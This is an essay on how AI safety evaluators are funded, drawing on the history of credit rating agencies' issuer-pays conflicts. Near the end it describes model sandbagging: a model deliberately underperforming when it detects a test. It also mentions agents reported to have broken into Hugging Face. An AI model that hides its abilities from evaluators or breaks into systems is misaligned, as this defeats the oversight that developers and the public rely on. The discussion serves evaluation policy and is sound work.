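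In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), Opp, Opp and Harris model a single agency that decides whether to spend money on finding out which securities are good. Investors in the model are rational enough to know when its ratings are worthless. If the rules give highly rated securities only a small advantage, the agency earns most by doing the research, since investors value the information. Such rules can even make ratings more informative. But once the advantage passes a certain size, the agency earns more by skipping the research and giving out high ratings. That threshold is lower for complex securities because they cost more to analyse.

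The model has only one agency, so issuers can't shop around, but ratings still become inflated. This suggests that limiting shopping may not be enough to solve the problem, and that governments should be careful about what benefits they attach to an AI evaluator's approval. Under Fathom's original scheme, a developer that feared a billion-dollar lawsuit would have reason to buy a certificate for the legal protection, even if it thought the tests were weak.

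Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has a milder form of the same worry. He told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. They may both be right, since a legal requirement covers companies that would otherwise refuse any outside test but gives them no reason to want a hard one.

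Congress tried to take the regulatory licence away from the rating agencies after the crisis. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gave every federal agency a year to find where its regulations relied on credit ratings, then required it to replace those references with its own standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators told banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower could pay, and replaced ratings of structured securities with a formula for calculating capital. The SEC took much longer and was still removing references to ratings from its trading rules in 2023.

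The section weakened the licence without ending it. It covered only federal regulations, so state insurance regulators could keep using ratings to set capital requirements for many bonds, and they still do. Pension funds and other investors kept rating requirements in their own contracts. When the Federal Reserve began buying corporate debt in 2020, it used ratings from the major agencies to decide which companies qualified. The three big agencies still issue the great majority of ratings. Regulators had trouble finding another measure that was as cheap, covered as many borrowers and came from someone outside the bank. Lawmakers who write AI evaluators into their rules may find them just as hard to remove.

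### Judging evaluators by results

Defenders of licensing can reply that the NRSRO category was a poor licence. For decades the SEC mainly considered whether the market already accepted an agency's ratings, and it set no limit on how many AAA securities could fail. When Congress created a formal registration system in 2006, it forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. An agency could therefore be wrong about thousands of securities without breaching the terms of its recognition. By contrast, Hadfield and Clark's regulators and the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would have to achieve a specified result.

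This reply shows that Scholl's comparison is too hasty, though the reply applies much better to the FRONTIER Act than to California's laws, which set no such result. Even so, the later history of the rating agencies is discouraging. The Dodd-Frank Act let the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's recognition for a class of securities if the agency lacked the resources to rate them with integrity, and required the SEC to consider whether the agency's ratings had been inaccurate over a sustained period. None of the three big agencies has lost its recognition this way.

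Judging AI evaluators by results would be harder still. Suppose an IVO verifies five models a year for five years, and each model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the IVO's work is careful and a 2 percent chance if it is careless. A careless IVO would have about a 60 percent chance of finishing the five years without a catastrophe, while a careful one would have about a 12 percent chance of at least one. A government that acted only after a catastrophe would therefore often leave a careless IVO in business and sometimes close a careful one.

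The government would therefore have to judge an IVO's work before anything went wrong. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order extra assessments to reproduce or check earlier findings, and the department could revoke a licence if an IVO strayed too far from its approved plan or its methods became obsolete. But officials would need enough expertise to recognize a weak evaluation, and Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators partly because governments lack it. Checking a sample of someone else's tests takes fewer people than running all of them, so the idea could work, but it needs a capable public body as well as a good statute.

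Officials would also have to be willing to punish evaluators. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. AI evaluation could easily end up in the same position. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the field is "not robust enough right now". If only two IVOs could assess the largest developers, closing one would leave the other with a monopoly and perhaps a long queue. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

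The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A small evaluator could hardly take on the work without some protection, since one large claim would bankrupt it. But that protection leaves the Commerce Department mostly responsible for deterring careless work.

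Under the FRONTIER Act as it stands, an IVO's favourable verdict would be worth less to a developer than a AAA rating was to an issuer, because a bad report wouldn't by itself keep a model off the market. The developer would have to respond to the report's recommendations and publish a redacted version, but the bill sets no fine for inadequate safeguards. The government could restrict the model only if the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom wants Congress to add ways of making companies fix weaknesses earlier, which would give the reports more force but also make a favourable one more valuable to the developer. In Opp, Opp and Harris's model, an assessor stops looking closely when its approval becomes valuable enough.

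## The view that developers should not pay their evaluators

Licensing schemes let developers keep paying their evaluators and are meant to limit the damage, but other people want the money to come from elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true third-party evaluation needs "true independence financially and otherwise". He asked whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report would stop getting work.

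People who share this worry disagree about who should pay instead. Some evaluators already rely on donations. Caroline Siegel-Singh and Anthropic favour paying evaluators from a common pool, and some researchers want governments to do the most sensitive testing themselves.

### What the September letter asks for

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to put evaluators inside the company. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories' minimum conditions are that frontier developers do not own or govern the evaluator, that it has no other significant commercial business with them, and that it accepts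 no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

These conditions would have ruled out some of the worst arrangements in ratings and accounting, such as rating fees that depended on a sale and Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron. But an evaluator could meet all of them and still earn its whole income from fixed annual fees paid by the companies it tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is stricter on this point and holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

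The signatories also want each developer to let several groups evaluate its models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This could help even if the developer pays them all, because a lenient report is easier to spot when others have examined the same model. This works only if every group can publish its findings.

### Evaluators that live on donations

METR, AVERI and Transluce are all non-profits, but a non-profit can still charge for its services, so an evaluator's written rules matter more than its legal form. METR runs mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Without that second rule, an executive could personally fund METR even though the company could not. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. These include its investigation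 of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

METR's rule on donations from AI company employees was once looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to money from individual employees, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such gifts below half of its funding. That limit was high, and METR was right to rule out these donations.

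AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Brundage, who runs AVERI, said his most confident view on funding is that an evaluator should have an explicit policy. Without one, it may drift towards taking money from the companies it audits and lowering its standards, as he thinks financial auditors did.

Both organizations accept free use of the developers' models. AVERI takes credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR describes its free tokens, the units developers use to bill for model use, as "significant". Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives and noted that several companies also provide it for research unrelated to any particular evaluation.

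Evaluators depend on developers less for credits than for access to unreleased models. If developers withdrew $5 million worth of tokens from an evaluator that spends $30 million a year, the evaluator could raise another $5 million and buy the same tokens at the ordinary price. It couldn't buy access to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Of the 15 evaluations of particular models that METR lists, only three had no company involvement. All three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

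### AVERI's unpaid audit of Google DeepMind

In August 2026, AVERI described an evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for it. The work was mainly a trial of a method for testing a model when the evaluator wants to keep its test questions private and the developer wants to keep the model private. Testing through the developer's ordinary service gives the developer the questions, which it could use to train its next model. If the developer instead hands over the model, it could lose its most valuable secret.

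AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. Both approved the code that would run there before the model and the encrypted questions went in. The questions came from an unused part of a safety test made by MLCommons, an industry body, so Google couldn't have prepared for them. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

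MINT Research describes weaknesses in the method, drawing on the project's technical report. AVERI could not see some of Google's code. Google's own services also verified that the enclave was running the approved code, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. The secure hardware added less than 5 percent to the computing needed, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. Even when the developer provides free computing credits, someone still has to pay for that work.

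AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report and published no safety score. The model was the fastest and cheapest in its family, so testing it was probably less sensitive than testing Google's best model. The audit shows that an evaluator can do technically demanding work for a developer without a fee. Because the report is confidential, outsiders can't use the audit to judge whether unpaid evaluators are stricter.

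### Whose money and friends count

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, The Straits Times reports. This is a sound response to concerns about direct payments, but Sacks's complaint is about indirect influence.

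The most elaborate version of the complaint comes from Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer whose post about METR drew nearly five million views in September 2026. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarizes his claims without vouching for them. Bass alleges that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose wealth includes Anthropic shares, indirectly funds METR with that wealth through two grantmakers, the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares didn't literally go to his organization.

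*Forbes* put the donated holding at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a damning report lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, a holding of that size would lose $77 million, slightly more than all the funding METR announced in August. A donor who cared only about the shares would have reason to want lenient reports.

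But Bass's argument depends on several more claims. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although the list is partial and includes funds that pool many people's money. Even if the money reached METR, the donor would have to want lenient reports and METR would have to know it. Bass also alleges that money from the same fortune pays for alarming journalism about AI. A theory in which the donor profits from both alarm and reassurance could explain almost any report METR might write, so it is very hard to test.

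The personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as conflicted.

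METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Readers can then discount a verdict, but they can't know by how much. A ban on social ties between evaluators and developers would be cleaner, but it is hardly workable for now because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them have worked or lived near one another. An evaluator could at least keep staff from assessing a company where their partner or a close friend works, which would be much easier than replacing the evaluator's donors.

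Donors also influence which questions evaluators ask. METR's mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and its donors presumably give because they share that concern. But a full evaluation also requires experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's description of guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues. An evaluator can report honestly on all its donors' concerns without ever examining whether a chatbot harms depressed teenagers.

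### Whether donations can grow with the work

METR's finances are the best evidence that donations can support a serious evaluator. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC. METR plans to spend the new money on work that includes studying what AI systems can do unaided, checking developers' monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents.

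The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $13.6 million is what METR reported to the tax authorities for one year, while donors often pay commitments over several years. Protos doubles the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, which assumes that the money is for immediate use and that METR can repeat the best half-year in its history. Even so, the increase is large for such a small organization.

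This funding is small compared with what developers can spend. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on its arrangement with Accenture, an average of at least $200 million a year. Barnes wrote that METR's recruiting was partly limited by fundraising, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". The few people METR could hire can usually earn much more at the companies it assesses.

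Donor funding faces a problem similar to the one that drove rating agencies away from investor-pays, because people can benefit from a published evaluation without helping to pay for it. Donors don't expect exclusive use of what they fund, so METR won't lose them the way the agencies lost subscribers when photocopiers made ratings easy to share. But donors can still move on to another cause, and Koivula and Tlaie's plan for paying AI assessors calls their present funding "brittle and unsustainable."

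Donations could probably support several organizations of METR's size, which might be enough to examine the few companies at the frontier. Donations are much less likely to fund regular audits of every developer that new laws may cover. An evaluator that expanded after one year of large donations would also be under great pressure to accept developers' money when donations fell.

### A common pool

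Companies and governments would both pay into Siegel-Singh's pool. Anthropic has said that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Brundage has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding, and of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor.

Koivula and Tlaie point to a much older example. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, as Germany's large inspection bodies are called. Because the association also insured the boilers, a careless inspection could cost it money. A pool that only paid AI evaluators would not have this financial reason to insist on good work.

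How much a pool protects an evaluator depends on whether developers can leave it. Suppose there are ten evaluators, each with an income of $20 million, and four developers provide most or all of the money in equal shares. One evaluator publishes a harsh report, and the developer it criticized stops paying. If the pool spreads the loss equally, each evaluator loses up to $5 million, a quarter of its income.

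| How the evaluators are funded | Loss to the harsh evaluator | Loss to each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays every evaluator directly | $5 million | None |
| Developers fund a voluntary pool | $5 million | $5 million |
| Governments provide half of a voluntary pool | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Developers must pay a levy by law | None | None |

A voluntary pool funded only by developers gives the harsh evaluator no financial protection in this example, and it gives the other nine evaluators a reason to wish the harsh one had been more lenient. The pool's main advantage is that everyone would notice if a developer left it just after a bad report, whereas a developer can let a single evaluator's contract lapse unnoticed. A levy removes the threat of withdrawal altogether, but it requires a law.

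Contributors could also capture the pool by controlling the people who run it. Each developer would like its rivals to face hard tests, but all of them would save time and money if every test were short and easy. A captured pool would therefore be more likely to set a low standard for everyone than to favour one company, and comparing developers' results wouldn't reveal the low standard. Giving governments and independent experts most of the board seats would help. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work, which would make a low common standard easier to detect.

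Whoever runs the pool would also have to decide which evaluator tests which developer. If developers could still choose among the evaluators paid from the pool, they could shop for a lenient one just as issuers did, even though no money passed between them. Brundage's alternative prevents this, because a developer that can't select its auditor can't reward a lenient one with repeat business. The developer would still pay the fee, so it would need a duty to pay even when it disliked the findings. Who selects the evaluator seems to matter more than how the evaluator is paid. The evidence on whether such arrangements have worked in other industries comes later.

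### Testing by the state

Governments can also employ the testers themselves. The UK has done this since 2023 through its AI Security Institute. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Sources of funding are not always separate, since the British institute also helps fund METR, which has a contract to advise the European AI Office.

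Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, drew on nine audit regimes to decide which work governments should do themselves. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are costly to check. They would leave most audits of management and computer security, and tests that need only ordinary use of a model, to private firms under public oversight. This division is sensible because it reserves public staff for the cases in which a private evaluator's mistake would be most dangerous and hardest for others to notice.

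Stein, Gandhi and colleagues think a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for auditing, comparable to the numbers in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Those industries show that governments can maintain large expert staffs. But civil service pay scales make it even harder for a public tester to compete on salary than it is for METR, and a tester that can't hire would have to rely on the developers' own explanations of their models.

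The more worrying objection is that a government may want its country's AI companies to grow quickly, and it can change what its testers do. In 2025 the Trump administration took "safety" out of the name of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and also tasked it with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. President Trump has since praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC.

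The British institute has met a different political obstacle. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving the institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026. British taxpayers kept funding the institute, but another government could keep it from the models it most needed to see.

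If several countries ran their own tests, it would be harder for one government to soften every verdict. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, ran a separate evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the same project as AVERI, using private questions suited to its national context. This protection is limited because most leading developers are American, and the US government could again decide who may test them.

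The strongest argument for a public tester is that a law can give it powers that no donation or pooled fund can provide. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove its supervisor for writing a hostile report, but a state tester that relies on voluntary agreements can lose its access much as METR can. To get the advantage Amodei described, a government would have to give its testers a legal right of entry and protect their leaders from dismissal over an unwelcome finding.

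## The view that the payment conflict is a secondary problem

A legal right of access helps an assessor only if its staff can recognize a danger when they see it. Some people conclude that critics of issuer-pays worry about the wrong thing. In their view, accuracy depends mainly on what an assessor can see and how well it can measure, and changing who pays improves neither. The change could even do harm if firms share less with outsiders they haven't hired or if assessors lose funding they need.

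Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends issuer-pays in *Credit Rating Agencies: Sending A Clear Signal* (2020). He compares it with investor-pays and with assigning agencies to issuers at random, and concludes that nobody has found a clearly better model. As evidence from the crisis, he compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to mortgage securities and CDOs in 2006 with defaults over the next ten years, and finds that higher-rated securities had fewer defaults. The web version of his paper lists no funder.

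Mandel's comparison tests only whether the agencies ranked securities in the right order. If 30 percent of AAA securities and 90 percent of BBB ones had defaulted, the order would have been right, but a pension fund that bought AAA securities because they were supposed to be nearly certain to pay would still have lost a lot of money. Mandel replies that agencies can be expected to judge only relative risk within a sector, because nobody can forecast how severe a downturn will be. That reply is hard to reconcile with his praise of ratings as a global standard of comparison, which requires a AAA mortgage security to be about as safe as a AAA company.

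He is more convincing on how investors respond to bias. He cites a 2019 study that found that bonds with inflated ratings defaulted more often, but that investors had already demanded higher yields on them. A regulation that refers only to the letter grade does not adjust for this bias.

### What an agency learns from its client

The best argument for issuer-pays is that clients tell an agency things they don't tell the public. Huang, Kraft and Wang (2019), in *Credit Rating Agencies and Accounting Fraud Detection*, tested whether this helps agencies notice fraud. A senior manager at a big rating agency told them in an interview that issuers usually hand over three to five years of earnings and cash flow forecasts. Analysts also tour the company's operations and question its top executives in private. Egan-Jones, which charged investors, relied on public information.

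Huang and Wang studied 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated. They started with a statistical model that predicts fraud from a company's accounts, its share price, bets against its shares and similar signals. They then added each agency's downgrades and warnings to see whether the predictions improved. The table shows the error rates they reported.

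| Information in the model | Honest firms wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | Fraudulent firms missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No credit ratings | 460 | 380 |
| S&P's negative actions added | 435 | 362 |
| Egan-Jones's negative actions added | 450 | 388 |

S&P also took its first negative action sooner, on average 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones. The acknowledgments in an early version of the study, which used a different sample, list a grant from Hong Kong's research council and a Moody's employee who answered questions about a database.

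A lead of three or four months is useful to an investor, but the gain in accuracy is small. Even with S&P's help, the model wrongly flags more than four honest firms in ten. S&P is also far larger than Egan-Jones, so private information may not explain the whole difference. Huang and Wang add that S&P, but not Egan-Jones, got better at detecting fraud after the 2008 crisis, when the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue and punish agencies. If the threat of punishment explains the improvement, S&P had not been making full use of the private information it already had before the crisis.

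*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that after Moody's and S&P began charging issuers in the early 1970s, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to agencies that still charged investors. But *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared corporate bond ratings and found no general advantage for either model. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay, while Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Differences between individual agencies seem to matter at least as much as who pays them.

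All of this evidence comes from ordinary companies and their bonds. Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts little shopping for ratings of simple bonds, so good results for those bonds are weak evidence about CDOs or AI systems.

Rating agencies can also get private information without being paid by the companies they rate. Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could make firms disclose some confidential information to every agency under controlled conditions. Ratings that a company did not request can also lead it to disclose more. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones started to rate their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. An AI law could likewise give evaluators access to unreleased models without letting developers choose or pay the evaluators.

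### S&P's ratings after the fees stopped

Douglas Lucas, who worked at Moody's and later analysed CDOs for UBS, examines the two years from July 2007 in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023). He chose this period because S&P had nothing to gain from pleasing issuers. Banks had issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006, but only $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. Lucas reasons that if the hope of new fees had been keeping S&P's ratings high, S&P should have corrected them during those two years.

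S&P downgraded many bonds, but not enough of them and not far enough. In April 2008 analysts at UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind the main subprime indices would lose some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 at AAA. It had cut only 29 to CC, the grade Lucas thinks all 292 deserved. In July UBS predicted that 257 bonds would lose everything, and all of them eventually did. S&P had rated 39 of these as investment grade. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts simply weren't good at judging credit.

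Lucas published the paper on his own website and names no funder. He measured S&P against forecasts from his former employer, although those forecasts turned out to be sound. The larger problem is that S&P could have had other reasons to move slowly. Investors like stable ratings, and a mass downgrade is an admission of error at a time when investors may be preparing to sue. Lucas considers whether banks might have punished S&P by taking other business away, and argues plausibly that they had given up on subprime securities and still needed S&P's ratings elsewhere.

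Lucas's figures for Fitch count against his conclusion. Fitch originally rated these products at least as generously as S&P did. By December 2007, it had cut the 815 subprime CDO tranches that both agencies rated by an average of 8.4 steps, while S&P had cut them by 1.9. Lucas attributes Fitch's larger cuts to better analysts. But if Fitch's analysts were that capable, poor skill is a weak explanation for the high grades they gave while there were still fees to earn. They did have worse news about house prices by the end of 2007, so the comparison doesn't prove that they knew the grades were too high when they gave them.

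Lucas thinks issuer-pays let S&P make money for decades without being good at its job, until its analysts lost the ability to do it well. In his account, the payment model did cause the failure, but slowly, and removing issuer fees would not restore the lost skill. He would instead require agencies to earn at least as much from selling research to investors as from rating issuers. Their rating income is now about 20 times their research income. Similarly, an AI evaluator that spent ten years running the easy tests its clients liked might have nobody left who could run hard ones when a public fund started paying for its work.

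### Conflicts when investors pay

Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. Suppose an insurer is about to buy $100 million of bonds. A harsher rating that raises the interest rate by half a percentage point is worth $500,000 a year to it. Once it owns the bonds, a downgrade lowers their market value and may force it to hold more capital. Mandel argues that having investors pay replaces one conflict with two, since they want cautious ratings before they buy and slow downgrades afterward.

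In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for NRSRO status. The agency had claimed not to know whether its subscribers held particular securities or were betting against them. In fact its staff knew some clients' positions, and Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst, received this information at least three times. The episode shows that an investor-paid agency can know which rating a client would prefer, but it does not show that Egan changed a rating to suit one.

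*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested whether knowing a client's investment position affects ratings. Graduate business students rated two companies, one safe and one risky, with access to the output of a standard rating model. They gave higher ratings when they learned that an important client owned the companies' securities, and lower ratings when the client was betting against the companies. The bias was smaller when the companies' other investors were sophisticated enough to notice it. Professional analysts might resist the bias better because they have careers and reputations at stake, but they would also have a real client to lose.

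There is also a theoretical case for letting sellers pay. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that when sellers commission certificates, buyers learn something even from a product without one, because a good seller would have bought it. When buyers pay, the certifier earns more if product quality stays unclear, since buyers then need more inspections. By this reasoning, customers would grow suspicious of a developer that never commissioned an AI audit. However, customers would first have to trust the audits, and critics of issuer-pays dispute whether they can.

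### Immature tests and scarce testers

The case for putting payment second is stronger in AI, because an independent evaluator can still miss what matters. For example, a model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does badly when it detects a test. Some sandbagging may be visible only in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes letting several outside groups read the chains of thought of the company's models.

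Suppose a model can break into a company's network on 40 percent of attempts but succeeds on only 5 percent when it recognizes a test. An evaluator funded by donations sees only the test results and honestly reports 5 percent. Another evaluator, paid by the developer, reads the model's reasoning and works out the true figure, but reports it as 30 percent. The second report is biased but far more useful than the first.

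Some tests are also too difficult for most outsiders to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It considered the equipment and skill this required "not commonly available outside of major AI labs", so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI says it changed the procedure in response to their comments over several weeks, and it published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. A reviewer in this position can find a flaw in the method, but still depends on the developer to run the experiment properly.

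OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models, or both. It says that good evaluation needs specialized expertise and stable funding, and that it wants the field to be "well-funded and sustainable". Some assessors decline the money, and OpenAI says it never ties payment to results. If every evaluator had to refuse payment, groups without rich donors might close, and the remaining few would have less time for each model.

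METR raised $71 million while refusing payment from AI developers, which shows that a famous evaluator can manage without it. A less established evaluator, such as a new group that tests for biological risks, may not find donors as easily. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of these payments, since it makes them and also reserves the right to approve what assessors publish.

### Why weak tests make payment matter more

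The immaturity of AI testing is a reason to worry more about the payment conflict, at least until the tests improve. A tyre inspector has less room to favour a client than an AI evaluator does, because anyone with a gauge can repeat a tread measurement. If every reasonable method puts a model's success rate between 28 and 32 percent, a paid evaluator can shift the result by only a few points without lying. If reasonable methods give anything from 5 to 40 percent, the evaluator can report 5 percent and defend every step.

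The effect of payment is also harder to detect in AI testing than in bond ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp noted for CEPR that independent honest errors in bond ratings should make some ratings too high and others too low. Honest errors in AI testing are more likely to understate the danger, because an evaluator can fail to draw out an ability that a model has, but is unlikely to be mistaken about seeing a model break into a realistic network. Even unpaid evaluators would therefore tend to err in the developer's favour, so a series of reassuring reports that turned out to be wrong wouldn't be enough to show that payment was the cause.

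### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

An experiment could vary payment and access separately. A public body might commission models with 20 hidden weaknesses and send them to evaluators who don't know what to look for. It would randomly assign who pays each evaluator and whether the evaluator gets limited or full access. Evaluators paid by the developer would have to believe that it could drop them afterwards, or the experiment would remove the pressure it was meant to measure. The table gives invented results for three possibilities.

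| Payer and access | Weaknesses reported if only access matters | If only payment matters | If payment matters most when access is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund, limited access | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Developer, limited access | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Public fund, full access | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Developer, full access | 16 | 8 | 15 |

Evaluators' private notes would also help show whether an evaluator missed a weakness or found it and somebody left it out of the report. Senate investigators obtained this kind of evidence about ratings. The S&P analyst who wrote that deals like Vertical were unlikely to perform had seen the problem before S&P rated the senior tranches AAA, so lack of skill can't explain that rating. One deal doesn't show how common such cases were, but a regulator with the power to inspect evaluators' files could count them.

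China may provide a test on a much larger scale. Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that agencies covering about 70 percent of the Chinese market experimented in 2024 with charging for access to their reports, as part of a move towards investor-pays. Of the non-financial companies they rated, 96.1 percent had AA or better, so the grades hardly distinguished one borrower from another. If the same analysts give a wider range of grades as more of their income comes from investors, payment by issuers was probably holding them back. If the grades stay bunched near the top, the agencies may lack the skill to tell borrowers apart, or Chinese investors may want high grades as much as issuers do.

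## Did payment by issuers inflate ratings?

Moody's started charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. During those four years, the same bond could have one rating paid for by its issuer and another paid for by investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference to test how the source of payment affects ratings, and it is the closest thing to an experiment that anyone has found.

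"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" examines corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's gave a bond a higher rating than S&P did, on average. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A recession or a new regulation should have moved both agencies' ratings without changing the gap between them.

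S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. In a 2011 summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered an issuer's interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or had weaker credit, whose issuers had the most to gain from a better rating. If S&P was trying to please clients, it would have favoured these bonds first.

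A higher rating isn't necessarily a less accurate one, which weakens the study. S&P may have been too harsh when it knew less about the issuers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* found that issuer-paid ratings became relatively better at predicting defaults, and it interprets the rise as a sign of better information. Analysts would also learn the most from private figures when a company has weak credit, so that part of the pattern fits either explanation. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and it doesn't obviously explain why higher fees went with higher ratings. Payment probably did raise S&P's ratings a little, but an effect this small can't explain how AAA-rated securities became worthless in 2008.

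### What a wrong assumption can do

The agencies could have failed in 2008 without any conflict of interest, by misjudging how many homeowners would default and how often they would default together. Misjudging how often they would default together matters most for the securities that were supposed to be safest.

Suppose a bank pools two loans of $100, each with a 10 percent chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. It sells a junior tranche of $100, which takes the first loss, and a senior tranche of $100, which loses money only if both borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, that happens 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the two borrowers always default together, it happens 10 percent of the time, and the senior tranche is no safer than a single loan.

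The expected loss on the whole pool is $20 either way. When defaults are independent, the junior tranche bears $19 of that and the senior tranche $1. When defaults always coincide, each tranche bears $10. An analyst could predict average mortgage losses correctly and still underestimate the senior tranche's expected loss by a factor of ten.

CDOs make the mistake much bigger. A senior tranche that fails 1 percent of the time is closer to a BBB security than a AAA one. Suppose a bank buys two such tranches from separate pools and divides them again in the same way. The new senior tranche loses money only if all four borrowers default.

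| Chance of a loss | Independent defaults, 10% each | Independent defaults, 20% each | Defaults always coincide, 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single loan | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Senior tranche of two loans | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Senior tranche of the CDO | 0.01% | 0.16% | 10% |

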